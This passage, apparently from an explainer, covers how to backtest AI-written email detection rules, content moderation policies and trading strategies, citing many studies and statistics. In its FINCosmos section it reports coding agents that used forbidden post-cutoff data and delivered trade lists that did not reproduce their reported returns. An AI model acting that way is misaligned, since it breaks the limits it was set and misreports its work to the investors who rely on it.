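Precision has the same problem. Sublime Security's default threshold for activating a rule automatically is 99% precision. According to the table, a rule would need 299 independent matches without a false alarm to demonstrate 99% precision at 95% confidence. None of the eleven ADÉ rules in the company's experiment had that many matches. One, for lookalike domains, matched six emails, all malicious, which is consistent with a true precision as low as 61%.

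The team should write down its pass marks before the replay. Otherwise, people who like the rule will tend to decide that whatever they see, such as 45 alerts a day, is fine. The team might require the new rule to catch every incident on a named list and stay under 30 alerts on the worst day, and ask for a written explanation of each attack that only the old rule caught. The marks should also state the smallest number of cases that counts as a test. If a rule has only three matches, the result is inconclusive, and the team can extend the record or send the rule's matches to a reviewer until there are more.

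### One sample email against years of experience

In Sublime Security's experiment, ADÉ wrote each rule from a single malicious email. Its eleven rules made 740 true hits and 16 false alarms, compared with 3,345 and 66 for the experts' rules. Two rules account for most of the difference in true hits. The experts' rule for fraudulent business emails with a mismatched reply address caught 1,557 malicious messages, while ADÉ's caught 35. Their rule for PDF attachments that ask the victim to phone a scammer caught 756, while ADÉ's caught 31. On the other nine rules, the experts had 1,032 true hits and ADÉ had 674. ADÉ came close to the experts on attacks with a distinctive form. It caught 239 emails that hid JavaScript in an image file, compared with the experts' 276, and 56 fake Microsoft Dynamics 365 forms, compared with 57. One email can be enough to write a good rule when every instance of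 an attack looks much the same, but it contains little information about how widely an attack varies.

Bertiger and colleagues combined the results into a score:

Score = ½ × [TP / (TP + FP) + U / (TP + FP)]

TP is the number of true hits, FP is the number of false alarms, and U is the number of true hits that no other rule in the company's standard set found. The first term is precision. The second raises the score of a rule that finds true hits the others miss, which matters to a team that already has hundreds of rules.

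Both terms are shares of the rule's own matches, so the score doesn't measure how many attacks the rule catches. For fake voicemail notifications, the expert rule made 304 true hits and 40 false alarms and scored 0.83. ADÉ's rule made 6 true hits and no false alarms and scored 0.92. Across the eleven pairs, ADÉ scored higher on five, lower on five and the same on one, and the averages were 0.83 for ADÉ and 0.86 for the experts. By this score the two are almost even, although the experts' rules made four and a half times as many true hits.

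All 16 of ADÉ's false alarms came from one rule, for emails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The expert version made 33 true hits and 2 false alarms, while ADÉ's made 116 true hits and 16 false alarms. This was the only case in which ADÉ's rule raised more false alarms than the expert version, and the only one in which it caught more malicious email. ADÉ's rule scored much lower (0.72 against 0.91), but a team that sends flagged mail to a reviewer might accept 14 more false alarms to catch 83 more malicious emails.

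Recall was especially hard to measure in this experiment because Bertiger and colleagues never specified what each of ADÉ's rules should catch. One fake Coinbase email could represent a single sender's campaign, all Coinbase scams or brand impersonation in general, and the same rule would have a different recall for each. A partial substitute would be the share of the expert rule's true hits that ADÉ's rule also caught. The published totals don't include this overlap, so even the 56 and 57 fake Dynamics forms may be mostly different emails.

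Two features of the test make its precision figures less certain. Bertiger and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 45,000 or so emails used for scoring separate from those ADÉ searched while revising its rules. If the two sets overlapped, the agent may have already removed the false alarms that the test was meant to find. They also list 18 withheld rules but report results for only eleven, without explaining the missing seven. If ADÉ failed to write a usable rule for some of them, the totals overstate its performance.

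The third feature is the choice of email. People had submitted the scored messages to Sublime Security for analysis over 14 days, and more than 5% of them were malicious, counting only the experts' unique hits. If 1 in 1,000 messages were malicious, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the combined precision of ADÉ's rules would fall from 98% to 45% or less. The real drop could be smaller, because harmless emails that someone submits for analysis probably look more suspicious than ordinary mail. Finding out how precise the rules would be for a customer requires a replay on that customer's own mail.

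### Rules written from threat reports

ADÉ writes a rule from an attack that has already reached the customer. Other AI systems write a rule from a published threat report, so the customer's logs may contain no example of the attack. To test such a rule, researchers stage the attack and check whether the rule detects it.

Cai and colleagues did this for SIGMERGE, a system built on a small language model that extracts attackers' commands from a report and writes Sigma rules for them. They took ten real reports, ran the attacks on a Windows 10 virtual machine and recorded 4,559 log events. All ten rules were valid, but only eight detected their attack. One failed rule's conditions were too strict. The other covered an attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail server that needed a particular environment, and the reported command did not run on the test machine. With two failures in ten, the true failure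 rate could plausibly be as high as 51%.

In a larger test, Cai and colleagues used variations on the same ten cases. They generated 200 malicious commands that did the same thing as the original attacks with different wording or settings, and SIGMERGE's rules missed 24 (12%). They also generated 600 harmless commands that resembled the attacks, and the rules flagged 43 (about 7%). They used the expert rules for the ten cases to label commands as malicious or harmless, so the test did not count a variant as an attack if the expert rule missed it.

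The 7% false-alarm rate applies to harmless events that Cai and colleagues wrote to look like attacks, and most events in ordinary logs look nothing like an attack. If a company logged 10 million events a day and one in 10,000 were such a lookalike, the rules would raise about 72 false alarms a day. Applying the 7% to every event would give more than 700,000. The share of lookalikes differs from company to company and staged tests can't supply it, but a replay on the company's own logs directly measures how many false alarms lookalikes cause.

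The staged attacks were still a better test than comparing each generated rule's text with an expert's, because two differently worded rules can catch the same attacks, and a rule that differs from the expert's by one overly strict condition may catch nothing. Cai and colleagues also measured how closely the texts matched, and SIGMERGE far outperformed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

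Microsoft researchers built a broader test of this kind, *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026). They staged attacks described in 37 public reports and recorded the logs. The full benchmark has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux machines, 17 on Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service (which runs applications in containers) and 8 on the wider Azure cloud. In each task, an AI agent receives a goal, such as detecting a command that schedules malicious jobs. It has to find the relevant report, explore the logs, try out queries and submit both a Sigma rule and a working query.

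The finished detection determines 65% of the score. The rest rewards intermediate steps, such as choosing the right report and log sources. For the query, the scorer calculates F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A second language model grades the Sigma rule. Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, the maintained version of the benchmark, reports that these grades correlated at 0.87 with human ratings on a sample of 20 tasks.

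The best of the 16 model configurations in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. That total includes credit for intermediate steps, so it doesn't mean the model detected 64% of the attacks. On the finished detection alone, it scored 0.372 out of a possible 0.65, or 57%. Across all models, scores averaged 0.585 on Linux tasks and 0.282 on cloud tasks, where an agent has to connect events from several logs. Opus 4.6's scores also varied widely between tasks, from 0 to 0.94 in repeated runs on half of them, so a good average for the model doesn't remove the need to replay each rule.

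Newer systems have scored higher. Microsoft updated its blog post *CTI-REALM* after testing Claude Mythos Preview, and the top three scores it lists range from 0.624 to 0.685. The lower two match the leaders in the original paper, so 0.685 must be the new model's score. Sakana AI tested Fugu-Cyber, which coordinates several AI agents, on the same benchmark, and gmagazine reports a score of 72.1%. With only 50 tasks, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 0.562 to 0.712, which includes the later Mythos result.

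In November 2026 the security company GreyNoise launched another index, which covers 46 models and 145 problems. Its tasks include writing rules to detect malicious network traffic and files. The index runs each rule against recorded data that GreyNoise labelled from its own observations of attackers, so it too scores what a rule does rather than how it is written.

CTI-REALM's scores are a poor measure of false alarms in practice. The scorer counts a result as correct if it fits a pattern for the technique. In one task, the pattern covers three Linux clipboard tools started from a command shell. An employee's harmless script that copies text with one of these tools would count as a correct detection, although an analyst would call it a false alarm.

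The logs are also short, covering one to three days per source, and the staged attacks ran in an isolated test environment with some harmless background activity. Even if a rule raised no false alarms in three days, the formula for quiet days would allow for false alarms on up to 63% of days. A three-day record can also miss the weekend, the weekly backup and the monthly software update, any of which could trigger a rule that had raised no alerts before. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't reproduce the data volumes of a working security centre or test rules that depend on long-term patterns of normal behaviour. A team that adopts a rule from a high-scoring model still has to replay it on several weeks of its own logs to learn how many alerts it will raise.

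## Testing a content policy against past moderation decisions

A content policy is harder to backtest than a fraud rule written in code. The fraud rule treats the same payment the same way every time, and a later dispute may show whether it was right. A content policy is prose, so a person or a language model has to interpret it for each post and may not do so consistently. The policy is tested against past moderation decisions, which people or software made under the policy it would replace. When the new policy leads to a different decision, the difference may be an error or the change its owner wanted.

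### Labels made under an older policy

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, where 20 expert moderators sorted 50,000 posts into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. A policy revision then changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts. Against the old labels, a model that applied the revised policy perfectly would score 80%, while one that still applied the old policy could score 100%.

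Platforms often give the enforcing model sample posts with the correct decisions, so old labels can also reach the model through these samples. When the samples kept their old labels, one model's precision on medium-risk posts fell from 64.6% to 47.6% after the revision. Lu and colleagues updated the labels in their own system, which compares each post with past cases, and its average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%.

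Some past decisions were wrong even under the policy of the time. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) judged 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by the platform's own policy. It found 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled harmful to be unsafe, along with 34.6% of a set of similar posts that Bluesky had left alone. This is another case of the selective-labels problem, because a new policy that caught those missed posts would appear to be raising false alarms.

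Relabelling the whole record after each revision is often impractical, according to *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025). Pinterest relabels only a small part of it. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of carefully labelled posts that experts maintain and relabel when a policy changes. Comparing the old and new labels shows what the revision does, and the company then scores its models and human moderators only against the new labels. The golden set deliberately contains extra rare and difficult posts, so estimating how many decisions would change across the platform requires a replay on ordinary posts.

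### Reviewing the decisions that flip

The team first writes down what the revision should change. It then applies the old and new policies to the same posts, using the same model and settings, and collects the posts on which the two decisions differ. As with access policies, the team reruns the old policy instead of using the historical decisions, because those also reflect changes in moderators and models.

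Reviewers then judge a random sample of the posts whose decisions flipped. They see each post and both decisions, but not which policy produced which, so they can't favour the new one. Where the policy changed on purpose, the team replaces the old label so that the next backtest doesn't count the intended change as an error.

Suppose the team replays 1 million posts and 20,000 decisions flip. Reviewers judge 400 of these and endorse the new decision in 240 cases, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is

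1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 points either way. About 12,000 of the flips are therefore right, and the true number is probably between 11,000 and 13,000. The other 8,000 or so are wrong, so the net gain is only about 4,000 decisions, with an interval from roughly 2,100 to 5,900.

The average may also combine a good change with a bad one. Suppose the new policy alone removes 300 of the sampled posts, and reviewers endorse 195 of those removals (65%). It alone allows the other 100, and reviewers endorse allowing 45 of them (45%). The new prohibitions mostly work, but the new exemptions may do more harm than good. The interval for the exemptions runs from about 35% to 55%, so the team should review more of them before deciding.

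The speed of language models limits the size of the replay. In the Bluesky tests, Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that speed, running one policy over a million posts would take two weeks. A random 100,000 posts would take about a day and a half and, at the same flip rate, still produce 2,000 flips to sample from.

The margin of error doesn't include disagreement between reviewers. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

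κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of posts on which two reviewers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Majumdar and colleagues had a kappa of 0.81 when they labelled the Bluesky posts. When two of them judged which of two models had made the better decision in cases where the models differed, it was only 0.27. In one case, a model had labelled a crude insult to Christ as intolerance and the other model had labelled it as rude. One reviewer accepted both labels, while the other preferred the first.

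Flipped decisions are likely to include many such borderline posts. If two reviewers each endorse 60% of the flips, they would agree on 52% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.27 would mean they agreed on only 65%. Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor training. The team may need to clarify the policy before it can trust the 60% endorsement rate.

A sample of flips also leaves out posts whose decisions should have changed but didn't, which happens often. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 images under different policies. Nearly every image was allowed under some policies and blocked under others. The paper's "policy shift score" gives credit only when a model correctly changes its decision along with the policy. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had an F1 of 61.0 out of 100 but a policy shift score of 2.4. GPT-5.4 had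 a slightly lower F1, 57.8, but a policy shift score of 45.5.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar test on text. The researchers took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rule it broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Two general-purpose models changed their verdicts in 64% and 82% of cases. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. A replay with very few flips may therefore mean that the model failed to apply the revision. To check, the team can review posts that the revision was supposed to affect but whose decisions stayed the same.

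### Separating the policy from the model and from chance

A decision can change between two runs because the policy text or the enforcing model changed, or because the model's output is partly random. A team can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Second run, compared with the first | What the flips measure |
|---|---|
| Same policy, same model | Chance |
| Same policy in different words, same model | Sensitivity to wording, plus chance |
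| Same policy, new model | The change of model, plus chance |
| New policy, same model | The policy revision, including its wording, plus chance |

If two identical runs over the million posts differ on 5,000 of them, chance could account for about a quarter of the 20,000 flips. Total scores are a poor guide to this randomness because individual decisions vary more than overall accuracy does. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports that across 45 configurations of moderation systems, each run five times, the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of automated grading, one model changed its verdict on 2.9% of items at least once in five identical passes, although its accuracy varied by only 0.36 points. Every change was on an item that the model rated close to 50–50. Another model changed 11 of 82 verdicts between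 two runs. Running each policy several times and taking the majority decision reduces this noise.

A policy's wording affects a model's accuracy more than most policy writers would expect. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 labelled playlist requests, rewriting the policy in several ways without changing its meaning. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least accurate. Changing the file format, for example to JSON or XML, also changed the accuracy. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had almost identical average accuracies, 0.7890 and 0.7897, a difference of one or two requests. But these two versions led to different decisions on some requests, and their accuracy differed by category.

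The order of the rules can matter too. When Li, Zhao and Xiao shuffled the rules in a policy, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell by 7.4 points. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), Willner and Chakrabarti, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook, likened the sections of a policy to a series of sieves, because a model tends to put a post in the first category that fits. An AI asked to add one exemption may also reword or reorder the rest of the policy, so a reviewer should compare the full texts of the old and new versions. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a history of every edit and the reason for it.

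If another company hosts the model, it may change without the team's knowledge. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that hosted models' moderation can change without documentation. Pinterest checks for this by periodically rerunning the same model and prompt on the same version of its golden set. Because the posts and the policy are the same, a significant change in the results points to a software fault, an altered component or randomness.

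### Choosing the model that reads the policy

Several developers now train models to apply whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI released two in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller 20b. Anyone can download them, so a team can keep an exact copy for later replays. OpenAI's report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), describes a test that gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. This is a strict test, since a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten independent policies would also score about 46%. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models.

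Newer results don't clearly favour the specialised models. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a small specialised model scored 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, and a much larger general-purpose one scored 88.8. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, of which people judged 2.7% unsafe, the specialised model Shieldstral flagged 34% under Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose model it was built from flagged about 10%. A team that replayed a policy with Shieldstral alone might conclude that the policy was too strict. Running a second model helps to find the cause, because a mistake that both models make probably comes from the policy's wording rather than from either model.

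### A policy drafted entirely by AI

Deep Policy Research, Wu and colleagues' policy-writing agent, expands a one-sentence definition in three rounds. In each round, it searches the web for topics the draft doesn't cover, turns passages from the results into rules, removes weak or duplicate rules, and groups the rest into sections.

In the test, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, applied each finished policy to a public OpenAI dataset covering sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. The table gives the average F1 over the five subjects.

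| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Six labelled examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Policy by OpenAI's general research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Policy by Deep Policy Research | 0.792 | 0.831 |

The AI-drafted policy improved on the one-sentence definition in eight of the ten pairings of subject and model. But the choice of model mattered more than the policy, as Qwen did better with the one-sentence definition than Llama did with the full policy. The labels also date from 2022, and when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its own 2022 dataset, it had to adapt one of its current policies to allow for changes since then.

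A second test used advertisements from the company Taboola and its expert-written policy. Wu and colleagues replaced one section of the policy at a time with an AI-drafted one and had GPT-4o apply the resulting policy. F1 fell only from 0.920 to 0.908 for exploitative advertisements and from 0.740 to 0.727 for misleading ones. For financial claims, it fell from 0.833 to 0.597, which is not far above the 0.500 scored with no section on the subject. Wu and colleagues explain that this section depends on company-specific standards and disclaimers, which are hard to find on the web.

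Three senior reviewers also rated the AI-written rules, but their ratings did not match the replay results. They gave the finance rules, which performed worst in the replay, the top mark for usefulness to the company in 74% of ratings. They gave that mark in only 32% of ratings for the rules on misleading advertisements, which performed nearly as well as the experts' rules. On the finance rules, the reviewers agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

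A policy can get a good F1 score and still contain flawed rules. One AI-written rule says that sexual messages often use fewer first-person pronouns and more second-person ones. The agent based it on a student newspaper's report about sex offenders. Another rule treats idioms such as "kill two birds with one stone" as a possible sign of violent content. The models in the test may have ignored these rules, but a model that followed them more literally might flag harmless posts. A person reading the policy would notice both rules immediately. The score also doesn't show whether a model removed a post for the right reason, or which users the wrong removals affected.

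### A commercial replay tool

Stream sells moderation software with a replay tool, described in its *Evaluations*. A customer saves a set of up to 1,000 items, written by hand or sampled from recent traffic. The first completed run becomes the baseline. After editing the policy, the customer runs the same set again and sees which items received different labels or a different recommended action, with totals for each label.

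The guide warns that a difference is "a change, not automatically a mistake", because deliberately tightening a policy also produces differences. The software still records each changed item as not passed, so a 98% pass rate means only that 2% of the scored items changed or hit an error. The customer can also replay each item under the policy that originally applied to it and compare the result with the original outcome. If nobody has edited that policy since, any differences come from the model, other parts of the system or chance.

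A set of 1,000 is small for judging a revision. At the flip rate in the earlier example, it would contain about 20 flips, and if reviewers endorsed 12 of them, the interval for the endorsement rate would run from about 39% to 78%. The tool samples the newest items first, so on a busy platform the whole set may come from a single afternoon. Customers can request items with particular labels, which helps with rare categories. Stream keeps only the last ten completed runs of each set, so a customer who wants a permanent baseline needs to save a copy.

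### What overall agreement hides

Most posts break no rules, so a policy can match almost all past decisions and still miss most violations. In *LLM-Mod* (2024), GPT-3.5 passed 92.3% of the allowed Reddit posts but caught only 43.1% of the violating ones. If 1 post in 100 broke the rules, GPT-3.5 would be about 92% accurate at those rates, while a model that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. Newer models catch more, but the best model in the Bluesky tests found only about two-thirds of the violations among random posts when given the full written policy.

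A random sample of flips has the same weakness. If 100 of the 20,000 flips involve threats of violence, a sample of 400 would contain about two of them, so the team should review all 100 separately. Some rules may not come up at all. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions on posts the platform had labelled, about 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either model, so the replay provided little evidence about how those rules would work.

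Averages can also hide harm to small groups. Suppose a policy wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts in a dialect that accounts for 2% of posts, and 0.8% of other harmless posts. The overall error rate is about 1%, which looks acceptable. Language models are often weaker in less common languages. On a general knowledge test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba, though OpenAI notes that this doesn't directly measure moderation. Mentions of a group can also mislead a model, as when GPT-3.5 flagged a harmless pun on the word "straight" as offensive. The team should report errors separately for each language and community it can identify, and have reviewers who know the dialect judge the flips. Majumdar and colleagues did not test for such bias.

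Appeals can correct wrongful removals in the record, but they rarely reveal harmful posts that stayed up, because the people who posted them had no reason to complain. Suppose a platform removed 10,000 posts, users appealed 1,000 of the removals, and moderators restored 400 posts. If the record contains only the original decisions, a new policy that leaves those 400 posts up appears to make 400 mistakes. The record should therefore include both the first and final decisions. Some of the 9,000 removals that nobody appealed may also have been wrong, since some users may not have known they could appeal or may not have thought it worth the effort.

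Some disagreements are about values, and no past decision can settle them. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, a medical policy allows nudity that a family policy blocks, and a model can apply either one correctly. Replaying past posts shows how many each policy would remove, but the platform's owners still have to choose between them. Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will come to prefer rules that models can apply easily, and backtesting could strengthen that preference. The expert-written advertising policy that Wu and colleagues reproduce bans images of marijuana leaves and content that is "culturally or religiously insensitive". Reviewers will probably agree more often about the first rule, so a team that kept only the rules with high agreement might drop the second, even if its users cared about it more.

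## Keeping knowledge of the future out of the test

A replay should give the rule only what people knew at the time of each decision. Later knowledge can get in through the test software, which may feed the rule data from after the simulated date. It can also come from the AI that wrote the rule, because its training text may describe how the period turned out. A team can find software leaks by examining the code and data, but this will not show whether the AI used knowledge of later events when it wrote the rule.

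### One trading day

Suppose a stock opens at $100 on Tuesday, closes at $103 and opens at $103.20 on Wednesday. A rule that buys stocks after a strong day needs Tuesday's closing price, so the earliest it can buy is Wednesday morning, at $103.20. Tuesday's opening and closing prices are in the same row of the data table, and a careless backtest uses the closing price to decide to buy but records the purchase at the opening price. It then credits the rule with the same $3 rise that triggered the purchase.

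If a rule uses information that wasn't yet available when it acts, every day of the test contains the error, even if the team correctly fitted the rule on earlier years and tested it on later ones. To prevent this, the team has to note when the last piece of information for each decision became available and when the rule acts, and make sure the information came first.

Knowledge of the future can also get into tests of fraud rules. Suppose a rule blocks any card with a previous dispute, but the payments table stores only each card's current number of disputes. If a cardholder disputed a March payment in April, the replay finds one dispute and blocks the payment, even though the count was zero in March. The rule therefore appears to catch nearly every fraud. To prevent this, the record needs to include the card's dispute count just before each payment.

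### How much each error adds

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured what such errors do to a backtest ("alpha" is the traders' word for returns that the overall market doesn't explain). They started from a clean test, in which a strategy uses data up to one day's close and buys at the next day's open. They then introduced one error at a time, keeping the stocks, years, trading costs and everything else the same. The tests covered large US and Chinese companies from 2016 to 2024 and used six kinds of strategy, ranging from a fixed momentum rule, which buys the stocks that rose most over the past 20 days, to neural networks.

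One error was the impossible purchase at the same day's open. Another was replacing ordinary moving averages with "centred" ones, which include data from up to three trading days later. The other three were buying at the same closing price that completes the signal, rescaling the data using averages from the whole record instead of the training years, and estimating which stocks move together using data from before and after the decision. The table shows the results for four of the strategies on US stocks, with forecasts five days ahead.

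| Change in Sharpe ratio | Momentum | Ridge regression | LightGBM (decision trees) | LSTM (neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test (actual ratio) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Centred averages | 0.00 | +19.43 | +20.11 | +4.67 |
| Purchase at same day's open | +5.41 | +21.65 | +22.83 | +4.26 |
| Purchase at same day's close | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.21 |
| Rescaling with the whole record | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
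| Links between stocks from later data | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

The Chinese results were similar, with gains of up to 26 points. Centred averages had no effect on the momentum rule because it doesn't use them. Buying at the same day's close distorted the results little because the signal contained nothing from after the purchase, even if no trader could act that fast. To confirm the cause of the largest gains, Zhang and colleagues hid each day's high, low, close and volume from the ridge strategy that bought at the open. Its Sharpe ratio for 2024 fell by 35 points in the US test.

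A Sharpe ratio of 20 is reason to suspect an error, since none of the clean strategies reached 1. Smaller leaks are harder to notice. If only one of a rule's fifty inputs used a centred average, the ratio might rise from 0.7 to 1.5, which would look like a good strategy. The three milder errors changed every result by less than 0.5, sometimes downward, so many of these changes may be due to chance. But a change of 0.3 still matters when the clean result is 0.5.

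### Headlines and web searches

News is harder to handle than daily prices because it can arrive at any minute. Backtests often match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with a closing price from 4:00 p.m. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, shows the effect on a simple rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline about good results and bets against it after bad ones. With headlines matched by date and trades at closing prices, the rule earned 32 basis points (0.32%) per trade. With headlines released at their real publication time and trades at the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Trades on the 178 headlines published after the close accounted for the difference. When matched by date, they earned 103 basis points each, more in total than the rule's entire profit.

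An AI author that can search the web during the test may find later information even if the team filters the results by date. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that people edit web pages without changing the publication date, and that search engines rank old pages partly by what later readers clicked. A search limited to documents from before 2020 can still return results shaped by the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Archives that store each page as it stood on a given date are safer. Of 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025, only 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias, the usual name for the use of later information in a backtest.

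### Checking a backtest for leaks

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, is one of two from November 2026 that automatically check agents' backtests for look-ahead. It picks a day, replaces every later price and headline with a random one, and reruns the test with the agent's recorded replies. Everything the agent saw up to that day must be byte-for-byte identical in both runs. Any difference means later data had reached the agent.

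Whether the check catches a leak can depend on the day the random data start. The agents in the benchmark decide after every fifth market close, so a headline that leaks one evening early changes what they see only if the random data start right after a decision day. When Wang chose the start days to fit this schedule, the check caught all 48 planted leaks. With fixed start days, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

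A team can test other rules the same way by randomising the record after some date and checking whether the rule's decisions before that date change. In the fraud example, randomising the April disputes would change which March payments the rule blocks, which would expose the leak.

The other benchmark, from *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that build their own backtests. A simulated investor gives the agent a vague request, and the agent has to ask for details, find data on the web and test the strategy without using anything from after a set date. Programs then check the data, test for look-ahead and recompute the reported results. Across 120 sessions, four coding agents delivered the strategy the investor wanted 25 times. Ten of those 25 sessions used data from after the permitted date, and one of the remaining 15 had look-ahead in the backtest. In the other 14,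 the agent's list of trades was missing or did not reproduce the reported returns. The simulated investor approved 23% of all sessions, but every approved session failed at least one of the programs' checks, so an investor's approval is poor evidence that an agent's backtest is sound.

### Asking an AI model to audit the backtest

A team could also have a second AI model read the backtest's code. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 pairs of invented backtests. The two backtests in each pair differed only in one planted flaw, which was one of eight types, such as look-ahead or unrealistic trading costs. Each backtest came both as code and as a prose description.

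The instructions made a large difference. When the main model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received no list of possible flaws, it found 35 of the 48 flaws in code (72.9%) but also flagged 45 of the 48 clean versions (93.8%). It often objected to safeguards, for example citing a line that prevents leakage as evidence of leakage. It found all six cases of look-ahead but only one of the six in which the code used the whole record to rescale the data. With a list of the eight types of flaw, it found all 48 flaws and flagged 10 clean versions. When it was also warned that clean backtests are common, it still found all 48 and flagged no clean versions.

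If one backtest in ten has a flaw, the precision formula from the section on detection rules implies that only about 8% of the flags the model raises without the list would be correct, which is no better than picking backtests at random. The perfect result is also uncertain, because with 48 clean cases the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 7.4%. At that rate, 40% of the flags would be false.

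The number of false alarms also depends on the model and the role it is given. With the same list and warning, GPT-4o mini also found every flaw, but it flagged 38 of the 48 clean versions. Telling DeepSeek to act as a risk manager instead of an auditor raised its false alarms from none to six. A team should therefore test an AI auditor on both clean code and code with planted errors before using it. The randomised-data check can then confirm or rule out many of its look-ahead warnings.

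### When the AI author remembers the period

Neither check can detect whether a rule's author drew on knowledge of the test period. Suppose that in 2026 a team asks an AI model for a stock strategy and tests it on data from 2020 to 2024. The model has read that chip makers soared and that several US banks failed in 2023, so it writes a rule that favours companies with growing data-centre sales and avoids banks with large bond holdings. The rule uses only data from before each trade, but the model chose its criteria with the help of hindsight. Human authors have hindsight too, but a language model may remember far more detail.

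*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked three models 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as a stock's closing price on a certain day. The models averaged 93% on how events had affected stocks and 85% on prices, where an answer within 1% earned full marks and one within 3% earned half. Newer models can also recall past market moves. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. For periods after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, the correlation fell to 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

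*Profit Mirage* also tested whether memory inflates trading results. Five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in two half-year periods. The first was in 2021, well within the model's training data, and the second was in late 2024, about a year after its cutoff. The market rose 13–14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower in the second.

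*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used a similar design with five large technology stocks. In 2021, three standard models beat holding the stocks by 14 to 21 percentage points. In late 2024, their advantage was 15 to 22 points smaller, and two of the three did worse than holding. Three commercial models whose developer says they contain no information from after January 2020 performed about equally well in both periods.

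### Memory or a different market

A change in market conditions could also cause a drop after the cutoff. Benhenda's comparison strategies have no memorized data, but their results relative to holding the stocks still changed between the two periods. A simple rule that buys recent losers did 11 points worse in the second period, random trading did 10 points worse, and a rule based on moving averages did 10 points better. Part of the drop could also be chance, because the benchmark reports only one result per model and period. Wang found that two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

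Testing an older model that knows neither period can help separate the effect of memory from a change in how hard the outcomes are to predict. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-72B for this purpose. Four newer models forecast companies' quarterly earnings, and their errors roughly doubled for results published after the end of their knowledge. The older model's errors grew by about as much, so those quarters were probably just harder to predict. Without the older model, the increase would have looked like an effect of lost memory. When the models ranked US stocks by expected return, the newer ones lost significantly more accuracy than the older one, which suggests that memory had helped them. For Chinese stocks, the difference was small and could have been chance.

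Another approach keeps the market data the same and changes only the date. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models monthly snapshots of the US economy and asked them to predict the market. Some versions stated the true date, some hid it and some gave a false one, shifted by five and a half years. Any difference in the answers must come from the date. When the date was visible, all six models from 2026 became more pessimistic about months that had turned into crises than about calm ones. The same pessimism appeared when Jia put the date of a crisis on other data.

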